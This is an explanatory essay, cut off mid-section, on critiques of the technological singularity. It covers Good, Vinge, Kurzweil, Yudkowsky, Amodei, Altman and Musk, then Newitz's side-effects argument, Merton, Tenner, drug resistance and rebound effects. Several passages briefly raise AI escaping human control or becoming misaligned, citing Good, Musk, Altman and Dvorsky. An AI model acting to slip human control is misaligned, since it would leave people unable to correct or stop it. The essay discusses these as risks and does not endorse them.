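# Critiques of the technological singularity: do transformative technologies always bring unforeseen side effects?

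## What the singularity means and what it is said to bring

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so deep that ordinary forecasting fails. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some forecasters expect the singularity within a few decades or sooner, and some of them expect it to end disease, scarcity and perhaps death. Critics reply that every transformative technology so far has solved some problems and created others that few people expected, so utopia is unlikely even if the singularity comes. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which singularity they mean, because people have used the word for several different forecasts since the 1950s.

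### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea behind the singularity to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

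Mathematicians and physicists use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a model breaks down. The word entered discussions of technological change through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam was remembering a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years who had helped to found modern computing. He described one conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gave no date for the conversation. The passage does not mention intelligent machines or indicate whether von Neumann would have welcomed or dreaded such a singularity.

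The argument about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and defines it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good expected very rapid growth in capability to follow, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

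Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machines more intelligent than humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) quoted both Ulam and Good and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essential thing was the creation of minds greater than human ones. He compared this change to one in evolution: animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge listed several routes to such minds (AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to human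 biology) and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws against it would not help much, because the competitive advantage was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

The best-known advocate since then has been the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. As Fisher and Severini explain it, Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. But he argues that each technology builds on earlier ones and has a steeper S-curve than the last, so the series as a whole follows an exponential curve. He calls this the "Law of Accelerating Returns" and extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. His 2024 sequel is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge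 with AI*.

These dated predictions have a mixed record at best. Adams's line did not go to infinity by 2025. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. The period Vinge predicted still has four years left.

### Three versions that predict different things

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and proponent of the singularity, was annoyed by how muddled the idea had become. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

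*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, though people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponentials, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's version of the singularity is called the *event horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. On this view, all progress to date has come from human brains, so a future shaped by smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky points out that you would have to play chess at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and you would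 have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

*Intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and Yudkowsky, and its core claim is Good's loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction going critical. Intelligence then keeps rising to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If the average is below one, a burst of progress dies away.

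The core claims support each other, and a person can believe all of them, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Someone who holds the strong event-horizon view must object that nobody can say anything about 2099, because that would require outguessing a mind smarter than their own. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion would object that the forecast is far too slow, because once machines do the research, its pace will depend on the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

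If the strong event-horizon view is right, nobody can promise that what follows the singularity will be pleasant, or list its side effects. This is awkward for optimists, but it also helps critics less than they might hope. Kurzweil (2006) avoids the problem by softening the metaphor. He says in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that seeing past the horizon is difficult, but that intelligence still allows us to make meaningful statements about what lies there.

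### Sudden, vast and good

Yudkowsky's schools differ over speed and predictability. None of them includes the claim that things will turn out well, though popular discussion usually adds it. A person can hold any of three claims without the others: that the break will be *sudden*, with most of the change arriving in a short time; that it will be *vast*, leaving a world very unlike ours; and that its outcome will be *good*.

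Vinge expected a sudden and vast change that would throw away the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and was frightened of it. Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, and given how people treat animals, that was perhaps not the scariest possibility. Even Vinge's best case, in which immortality would be achievable, has a flaw. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", and a mind that kept growing might have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

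Kurzweil expects the singularity to bring vast and beneficial change, but not suddenly. Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly, he agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event" and gave the internet as an example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million. This was the same step on a logarithmic chart, but its consequences were far more transformative.

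One can also expect a good outcome without any break. Vinge described this as the world we would get if machine intelligence proved impossible. Hardware would stop improving, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age and as the end of progress. A sudden break that changes little is the strangest combination, and none of these writers predicts it, but it is coherent. If the physical limits in Yudkowsky's chain reaction lay only a little above human intelligence, the explosion would end quickly and leave a world not so different from the present one.

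Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish the question of whether advanced AI will transform society from the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. They note that the first question is logically prior and gets less attention. Evidence on one question does not carry over to the other. Proof that AI speeds up research, for example, would support the prediction of a sudden break but do little to show whether the outcome would be good.

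### What the hopeful versions promise

The most detailed promises come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects the idea of an instant transformation and asks instead what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system might deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that period. Amodei's list includes:

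- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases
- prevention of most genetic disease, and probably of Alzheimer's
- a human lifespan of about 150 years, double the present one

Amodei describes these as guesses about a world in which everything goes right, and deliberately leaves out the dangers. He discusses them in a later companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Critics could cite even the hopeful essay, because Amodei concedes there that he expects AI's effects to be "even more unpredictable than past technological changes".

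Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is less specific about the benefits and more open about the harms. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that the takeoff has already started but is happening "bit by bit", along one smooth curve. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and argues that with these and good governance, people can in theory have anything else. People will still love their families and swim in lakes. But Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and warns that a small misalignment (a gap between what an AI does and what people want from it) can do a great deal of harm once hundreds of millions of people use the system. Altman cites social media feeds as an existing example, because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling but work against what those people want in the long run. Altman expects that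 society will make plenty of mistakes and that "some things will go really wrong", but that society will learn and adapt quickly.

Elon Musk has made the boldest claim about scarcity. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he predicted that money would stop mattering by 2036 and that AI and robots would bring deflation (Kanchwala, *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*). According to a Chinese report by 凤凰网, *马斯克预言：2036年金钱将失去意义* (2026), the interviewer suggested that people who had bought shares in Musk's companies might not agree that money would be worthless in ten years. Musk replied by asking what anyone would need money for once machines produced more goods and services than everyone together could consume. By September he had softened the prediction somewhat, saying that money might "not even matter" in an "age of abundance" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter'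 in the future*).

Musk does mention a very serious downside. *Elon Musk on AI*, a forum user's summary of the July interview (SmokingJoe, 2026), reports that he doubts humans will still be in control in ten years and accepts some risk of catastrophe, which he had earlier put at 10 to 20%. The summary is informal, but *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, by a Chinese commentator (席, 2026), reports the same remark about control.

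Kurzweil's 2024 book seems the most open to criticism on this point. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) reads the book as a vision of humanity transcending its limits and faults Kurzweil for neglecting the ethical, social and existential dilemmas such changes would raise.

### What AI can do as of December 2026

Altman also predicted in 2025 that the following year would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and it did. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after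 several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less dependable across ordinary paid work, though they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

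### Side effects and two senses of utopia

A side effect is a consequence of a technology other than the purpose for which people adopted it, and a harmful one unless otherwise stated. An *unforeseen* side effect is one that nobody is on record as predicting before the technology came into wide use. This excludes harms that somebody predicted and everybody else ignored, which makes the definition hard to satisfy. Vinge wrote about both human extinction and "true technological unemployment" in 1993, decades before most people had used an AI system, so if either comes about it will be a foreseen side effect, even if it surprises the people affected.

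"Utopia" can also be meant strictly, as a world without serious problems, or loosely, as a world far better than ours that still has some. Amodei's forecast is loose even on its own optimistic terms, since he would not be surprised if some rare and difficult cancers persisted. Altman expects some things to go really wrong, so he is not promising a strict utopia either. Musk comes close to promising one on scarcity, but adds that humans may no longer be in charge. A critic who shows that advanced AI will bring serious new problems has therefore refuted only a strict utopia, which Amodei and Altman never promised. To refute a loose one, the critic would also have to show that the new problems will be big enough, or last long enough, to cancel out most of the gains.

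## The argument that a technological break will not bring utopia

Most of the case against a technological utopia appears in *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, a short 2010 essay by Annalee Newitz, a journalist who edited the science and science-fiction website io9, where it was published. Newitz had met a believer who said that after the singularity, eating a potato chip would bring sublime ecstasy, because our heightened senses would let us concentrate completely on it. Newitz saw this as the heaven of Sunday school with nanotechnology in place of God, and as a failure to imagine how technology changes a society.

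Newitz argues mainly from history. Penicillin was a "Singularity-level" technology because it cured diseases that had been killing people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. The machines of the industrial age did things that had been impossible a hundred years earlier, and pamphlets of the time promised an age of leisure. But when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found that pollution and factory towns had wrecked people's lives. Newitz concludes that new technologies "fix some things, and then cause new problems we hadn't anticipated".

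Newitz distrusts any forecast that resembles a religious myth about paradise, and thinks that people who expect paradise plan badly for trouble. Newitz also argues that a big enough technology changes its users so that they no longer want what their ancestors wanted. For example, we now spend much of our effort trying to undo the effects of industrialisation. If wants change in this way, the future probably won't be one in which today's wishes all come true.

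### The historical argument, step by step

Newitz does not set out the argument from history formally. One way to do it is:

1. An AI capable of causing a singularity would be a transformative technology.
2. Every transformative technology so far has caused serious problems that people did not expect.
3. What has been true of every transformative technology so far will be true of the next one.
4. So a singularity will cause serious problems that people do not expect.
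5. A utopia has no serious problems.
6. So a singularity will not bring utopia.

The argument has a small gap, because utopia could still arrive later if people solved the new problems and no others followed. The critic must therefore also assume that the problems last or that new ones keep coming.

Few people would deny that such an AI would be transformative, but it is harder to say which past technologies belong in the same group. Newitz picks penicillin and industrial machinery, which are about as famous for their side effects as for their benefits. Examples chosen this way will always support the conclusion that transformative technologies have unforeseen side effects. A fairer test would choose technologies for their benefits alone, such as refrigeration, printing and anaesthesia, and then look for harm. Many of them probably did cause serious harm (the chemicals in refrigerators damaged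 the ozone layer), but it is not obvious what serious harm anaesthesia caused.

The claim that people did not expect the problems is weaker than the claim that the problems were serious, and Newitz is inconsistent about it. At one point Newitz writes that the new problems "might have been inconceivable" before the technology existed, but later allows that we could anticipate them, and even prepare some backup plans, if we were not so busy dreaming of paradise. Planning is close to useless if the problems are inconceivable, but it is what we ought to be doing if we can anticipate them. Newitz also writes that penicillin left us "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long term. This seems exaggerated, since most people who take antibiotics for a bacterial infection still recover, but the argument only requires resistance to be a serious problem, which it is.

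Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for predicting the next case, puts the chance that an unbroken run of *n* cases continues at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Newitz's two cases would give 3/4, and twenty cases would give 21/22, or about 95%. So even a modest number of well-supported cases would make a strict utopia unlikely. But the formula assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. People who expect an intelligence explosion deny this, because they expect AI to design better versions of itself, which earlier technologies such as penicillin did not do.

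Finally, the argument uses a strict definition of utopia, and some people do hope for something close to it. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book critical of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, describes Kurzweil's singularity as a world without poverty, disease or want, where machines satisfy every desire at once. The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing Becker's book in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), quotes "perfect health" and immortality among Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity. The argument applies to hopes like these but not to the looser utopias of Amodei and Altman, which would fail only if new problems cancelled most of the gains. Newitz does not seem to believe that this happened even with industrialisation, which Newitz writes in the same essay "laid the foundations for a better, more productive society".

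### Why the title is too strong

This argument does not show that the singularity won't happen. A technology with terrible side effects can still arrive, even quickly. In a companion piece for io9, *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?*, Newitz defined a singularity as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not comprehend its rules and technologies, and said that the industrial revolution and the information age might both qualify. If they do, there have already been two singularities, and the pollution they caused would be a weak reason to rule out a third.

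If anything, the side effects are evidence of how large the change was. Newitz says it is only a slight exaggeration that we no longer live on the planet people lived on in 1750, which fairly describes a vast break in history. Whether the next break will be sudden depends above all on recursive self-improvement, which Newitz does not discuss. The essay does give us a reason to doubt that the outcome will be perfect.

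### Always, usually, or worst when unexpected

Critics who make stronger claims about history need more evidence, and the French philosopher Jacques Ellul made about the strongest claim possible. Countercurrents' *Jacques Ellul a prophet for our tech saturated times* (2018) quotes him as writing in 1954 that every technical application has unforeseeable secondary effects "more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been". If this were true, it would rule out even a loose utopia, because every invention would leave us worse off. But a single exception refutes it, and anaesthesia is one for anyone who prefers surgery with it to surgery without it.

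The archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw defends a milder universal claim. In *The Archaeology of Innovation*, he writes that the outcome of human interventions in the environment "is never what it was intended to be". He explains that people act on a picture of the world that is much simpler than the world itself. A universal claim needs an explanation like this, since nobody can inspect every case, least of all future ones. But an optimist could reply that if the trouble comes from the limits of human minds, a better mind might have less of it. Van der Leeuw himself suggests that computers could help us overcome those limits. Yet he also argues that as societies have learned to process more information, the reach of their actions has grown faster than their understanding. So it is far from clear that a superintelligence would escape the pattern, but his explanation doesn't show that it couldn't.

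His longest example is the western Netherlands, in the chapter *Solutions Always Cause Problems* (2019). Early farmers there drained peat marshes to grow crops. Dry peat oxidises and shrinks, so under intensive farming the land sank by about a metre a century. By 1408 people had begun using mills to pump the water out. The wetter soil gave poorer harvests, and the growing towns had little wood left to burn, so farmers dug up their peat and sold it as fuel. This turned fields into lakes, which threatened to flood the remaining land during storms. Rich townspeople later paid to pump some of the lakes dry with rows of windmills, and found good soil at the bottom.

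In Holland, almost every fix caused the next difficulty. But Holland is only one region, and its people did rather well during those centuries, when Amsterdam became one of the capitals of the world. If solutions always cause problems the way they did there, the side-effects argument is right about strict utopias but weak against loose ones.

The claim that side effects "always" follow also becomes trivial if any unintended outcome counts as a side effect. An outcome can differ from the plan without being bad. Econlib, an online library of economics, gives the example of Adam Smith's "invisible hand," by which people who seek only their own gain unintentionally serve the public interest. That would confirm Van der Leeuw's "never what it was intended to be," but the side-effects argument requires unintended consequences that are seriously harmful.

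In *Archeology of innovation* (2012), a post on the blog Physics of Finance, the physicist and science writer Mark Buchanan recommended van der Leeuw's work and asked, with a careful hedge, why innovation is "always (it seems)" leading to unintended consequences. He blamed past innovation for the sharp loss of biodiversity that scientists expected over the next few generations. He concluded that we should not trust innovation blindly to rescue us from problems that innovation caused, and that we need to innovate differently and more predictably. Someone who expects a singularity could accept all of this advice, since it concerns how to innovate.

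A critic can also make the weaker claim that transformative technologies usually, rather than always, cause serious and lasting problems. Problems would then no longer be certain, but if four out of five such technologies had caused them, it would still be unwise to plan for a world without any. Supporting this claim would require a count from a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, with some measure of how bad each side effect was and how long it lasted. Researchers have barely started on this. *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, a volume edited by Sveiby, Gripenberg and Segercrantz, reports a search of a large database for articles on the unintended and undesirable consequences of innovation. The search found 26, or about one for every thousand articles on innovation, a share that had not changed since the 1960s. Critics therefore lack the data to say "usually",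 but so few people have looked for harms that the shortage of documented cases should not reassure optimists.

The most interesting version of the argument holds that the worst problems will be the ones nobody expected. Newitz warns that "the future is a mutated bacteria that you never saw coming". To support this claim, a historian would need to find out what people predicted before each technology spread, rank the harms that followed, and check whether the worst were mostly unpredicted. That is harder than counting side effects, because people remember surprises better than they remember earlier warnings. The argument also limits what a critic can say about AI, since any particular disaster the critic names is no longer unforeseen. The critic can say only that even a long list of AI risks probably leaves out something important.

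Responding to Newitz on Boing Boing, the novelist Cory Doctorow agreed that futurists often imagine technology advancing just far enough to be useful and stopping before it causes any upheaval. The record industry, for instance, correctly predicted that there would be a disc player in every room and that people would buy all their music again on compact disc. It did not foresee that the same progress would soon let them copy those discs and share the music over the internet.

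When a forecast is hopeful, such as one in which AI becomes good enough to cure most diseases, we should ask what else an AI that good could do and who would be using it. The compact disc case also shows that a side effect can be a disaster for one group and good for another, since many listeners were delighted.

Doctorow disagreed with Newitz about fiction. Novels such as Vinge's *Rainbows End*, Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular* and Karl Schroeder's *Sun of Suns* are about problems hidden in solutions, as are the novellas Doctorow wrote with Charles Stross. Doctorow thought the singularity in literature mostly serves as a straw man for attacking the idea that technology cures everything. He conceded that Newitz might be right about people who treat the singularity as a scientific prediction or a social project. The fiction also makes it harder to judge whether a side effect was unforeseen, because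 novelists have imagined a huge number of ways for advanced technology to go wrong. A story that explains how a harm would arise probably deserves some credit for predicting it, but readers can't tell it in advance from the hundreds of stories that won't come true.

### The comparison with religion

Others noticed the resemblance before Newitz. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" comes from a character in a Ken MacLeod novel, and MacLeod says he took it from a satirical essay in an early-1990s issue of *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of such futures. In a profile of Kurzweil that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Doctorow could not decide whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. Some believers embrace the resemblance. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.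 Andreessen's list of "patron saints" starts with the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that aims to speed up technology and calls itself a "meta-religion".

A recent example of the charge is Sam Kahn's *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (November 2026). When Kahn heard Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036, he at first took it seriously as a forecast by a well-informed businessman. He then decided it was instead a vision of the end times from a man with products to sell, much like a preacher who announces that the millennium is coming and asks for donations. Kahn finds the same pattern in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, which compares the beings who run the simulation to gods and says that an afterlife would be a real possibility. Kahn reads the paper as placing God in the future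 instead of in the sky.

Even if Kahn is right about all of this, the forecasts could still be true. Musk's interest in selling things is a good reason not to take his word for it, but whether money will matter in 2036 depends on what machines can produce by then, what stays scarce and who owns it. Kahn does remark that there is no particular reason to think AI will eliminate money. If he had developed that remark, it would be a stronger objection to Musk than the comparison with preachers. Religions have also predicted the end of the world at least as often as paradise, so a critic who dismissed every forecast that resembled scripture would have to dismiss warnings about AI catastrophe too.

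*Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, by the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, retells a dispute about progress that long predates its application to AI. Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was only a disguised version of the Christian end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, so they began to see history as their own work. But Christianity had left them expecting answers to questions such as what history is for, he argued, and they stretched a sensible idea of progress to supply them. Moynihan prefers Blumenberg's account. He thinks religious echoes in talk about AI should make us vigilant about how we frame the subject, but don't show that the risks are unreal.

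Blumenberg's distinction is useful for judging claims about AI. "AI will speed up medical research" is an ordinary claim that evidence can support. "AI will end all human suffering" may be the same claim stretched to fill the place of heaven, and a sceptic should examine the stretched part first.

Wishful thinking is another reason to be suspicious of utopian forecasts. If many clever people believe a forecast, that is normally some evidence for it, because fewer of them would believe it if it were false. This doesn't hold when people would find the forecast attractive either way. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, Michael Shermer, who writes about science and pseudoscience, says he is for immortality but becomes suspicious whenever a prophet schedules the biggest event in human history for the prophet's own lifetime. He would like to hear, for once, of something due in the year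 7510. If wishful thinking is enough to explain a belief, the belief tells us almost nothing about whether the forecast is true, and we have to look at other evidence.

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan notes that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He bases his own doubts on comparing Kurzweil's claims, such as those about reverse-engineering the brain, with what is actually happening in science. That is the right sort of check, although its results can go out of date within a few years. The futurist George Dvorsky, who objected to a journalist's description of the singularity as faith-based, may be wrong, but he appealed to a danger rather than to faith or a promise of heaven. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with the author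 Ramez Naam, he pointed to the real possibility that our technologies will escape our comprehension and control.

### When the technology changes what people want

Newitz's claim about changing wishes has better support than the potato chip example. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) identifies three domains in which technology alters moral beliefs and practices: how we make moral decisions, relate to other people and perceive situations. Mechanical ventilators are a well-known case. Once a machine could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors needed the concept of "brain death", and families faced a new kind of choice.

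Still, some wishes change much more than others. People in 1750 did not want to lose their children to smallpox, and neither do we. Newitz's own example is also doubtful, because the workers of Manchester presumably disliked breathing smoke as much as their descendants would. The amount of smoke changed, and so did how much people were able to give up to be rid of it. The claim is therefore a strong objection to detailed pictures of future pleasure, but a rather weak one to Amodei's list of diseases to prevent.

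The argument is stronger against immortality. Newitz says that people will live forever only by becoming creatures so different that "living forever" no longer means the same thing. Vinge made a similar point in 1993. Someone who wants to live for ten thousand years presumably wants to still be the same person at the end. If lasting that long requires becoming somebody else, the technology could work perfectly and that person still wouldn't get what they wanted.

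Changing wishes also complicate the critic's argument. If we cannot tell what people will want after a singularity, we cannot easily tell what they will count as a serious problem. They might be miserable in a world that looks wonderful to us, or content in one we would find appalling.

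## How useful technologies cause problems

To predict whether a new technology will cause problems, we need to know what caused earlier problems and whether the same causes would still operate if a superintelligence designed the technology. A list of past examples, however long, is not enough. Some problems arise because people do not know enough, and a superintelligence should help with those, but others would arise even if everyone knew exactly what was coming.

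### Merton's sources of error

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the classic 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, gives five reasons why deliberate actions so often have unexpected results. People may not know something important, perhaps because finding out would have taken too long. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they never consider the later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act on a basic value regardless of the consequences, as early Protestants did when their hard work and thrift made them rich and eventually less austere. Finally, making a prediction can help to stop it from coming true. Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent that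 outcome.

More knowledge would correct ignorance and most errors, but it would help less when someone is in a hurry or thinks an action is right regardless of its consequences.

Merton later stopped distinguishing "unintended" from "unanticipated" consequences, and most social scientists have followed him. But a doctor who prescribes a drug usually anticipates its side effects without intending them, and has decided that the cure is worth it. A fair number of the harms that critics call unforeseen were probably also expected and accepted.

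### Tenner's revenge effects

Merton wrote about social action in general. The historian Edward Tenner applied the idea to technology in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), a large collection of cases in which a successful technology ends up working against its own purpose. He called these "revenge effects" and sorted them into five types:

- *Rearranging* effects move a problem somewhere else. Air-conditioned subway cars can heat the platforms by as much as 10°F, as Publishers Weekly noted in its review of *Why Things Bite Back*.
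- *Repeating* effects make people do a task more often. Better household appliances raised standards of cleanliness, so people spend as long on housework as before, in an example from the website Farnam Street.
- *Recomplicating* effects make a simple task harder, as when a guest needs an app to turn on the lights.
- *Regenerating* effects bring a problem back in a worse form, as when pests become resistant to a pesticide.
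- *Recongesting* effects fill up whatever space the technology opened, as when a new road clogs with traffic.

Tenner wrote that "the real perils are not those we feared", though he did not think technology was leading us to ruin. The line comes from the end of his book, and kingrpaul quotes it in *Things Do Indeed Bite Back*. Newitz says much the same about the worst problems. Tenner's anecdotes can't show whether they are right, because he chose them for their irony.

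The types describe outcomes but explain little about causes. The London Review of Books' reviewer could find no single mechanism behind the cases in Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back*. A beetle that survives a pesticide gains an enormous advantage over other beetles, the reviewer wrote, but there is "no reproductive prize for malfunctioning microcode". The reviewer also doubted that revenge effects differ deeply from side effects, since the difference depends on how one describes the technology's original purpose. Making sport boring is a revenge effect of sports technology only if the technology was meant to make sport more exciting.

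Tenner's most useful observation may be that technology tends to turn acute problems into chronic ones. In the late 1970s, faster medical evacuation sharply reduced the number of Americans who died of serious head injuries before reaching a hospital. As a result, many more people survived with severe brain damage and needed daily care. Few of them or their families would have preferred death, so faster evacuation was still progress, even though it created a serious and lasting problem.

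### Rivals that adapt

Resistance is the clearest mechanism of all, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that one bacterium in a million can survive a drug. The odds of resistance, meaning the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one, are then about one to a million. If the drug gives the resistant strain enough of an advantage that its odds grow by 10% each generation, then after *n* generations the odds are 1.1ⁿ/1,000,000. The strain makes up half the population when the odds reach one:

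1.1ⁿ = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations.

For the first 97 of those generations, the resistant strain is less than about 1% of the population. So for two-thirds of the time the drug seems to work almost perfectly, and a doctor who judged it by results would see little reason to worry. Starting with a rarer strain doesn't help much. If only one bacterium in a billion were resistant, the strain would need about 217 generations, only about 50% more. Using the drug more sparingly would help more. If that made the odds grow by 5% instead of 10%, the strain would need about 283 generations.

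How long this takes depends on how quickly the organism reproduces. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through 145 generations in three days, while an insect that breeds once a year needs 145 years. The 10% figure is only an illustration. A drug that kills nearly all susceptible bacteria gives resistant ones a far larger advantage.

People also adapt, and faster than bacteria, because they can think about what they are doing. A reviewer for the Center for Applied Policy Research mentions Tenner's example of home security systems, which protected their owners but may have pushed crime elsewhere and reduced security overall. Spammers, tax avoiders and hackers all study the defences against them. In each of these cases, as with the bacteria, an opponent benefits when the technology fails.

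### Rebound

Even when nobody opposes a technology that saves a resource, people sometimes respond by using more of that resource. *Quotes, data and comments* reproduces a passage from *The Coal Question* (1865) in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect that using fuel more economically would reduce consumption. More efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people found more uses for it and the country burned more coal.

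Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. In the simplest model, the amount of a service that people use is proportional to its price raised to the power −ε, where ε is the elasticity. If efficiency doubles and the price of the service halves, people use 2^ε times as much of it. Each unit needs half the energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). Energy use rises by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 29% at 0.5. It stays the same at an elasticity of one, where people spend the entire saving on more of the service.

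In the model, energy is the whole cost of the service. But Jevons warned that a better engine costs more to buy and maintain. If fuel is only half the cost of running a machine, doubling its efficiency cuts the price by a quarter rather than a half. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, energy use would then fall by about 23%. So Jevons's result requires both that demand respond strongly to price and that fuel make up most of the price of the service.

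Economists express rebound as the share of the expected energy saving that is lost because people respond to greater efficiency by using more. For drivers who buy more efficient cars, it is at most about a third, according to the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Across whole economies it is probably larger, because money saved on fuel is spent on other things that use energy. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects*, a review of the evidence, concludes that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Researchers at CREDS, a British energy-research centre, found an average of 58% in 21 modelling studies, though they stress that economy-wide rebound is extremely hard to measure. These figures suggest that efficiency usually saves some energy, but much less than engineers would calculate. The effect of price is also hard to isolate in AI.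 Fortune (2026) reported in June that use of tokens, the units of text that models process, grew by 450% in a year while their cost halved, but in September Fortune (2026) reported that cheaper tokens had not led to a rush for the best models.

People who drive more presumably enjoy the trips, so rebound is harmful only when the extra use hurts others or exposes people to a danger they had been avoiding. Flood defences, another of Tenner's examples, encourage people to settle on flood plains. If a wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, but the amount of property behind it then grows twentyfold, the expected yearly damage doubles.

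### Harm that appears only at scale

A technology can pass every reasonable test and still do great harm once millions of people use it. One reason is that trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000 and its makers test it on 3,000 people. The chance that the trial includes no injury is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If ten million people then take the drug, it will seriously injure about a thousand of them.

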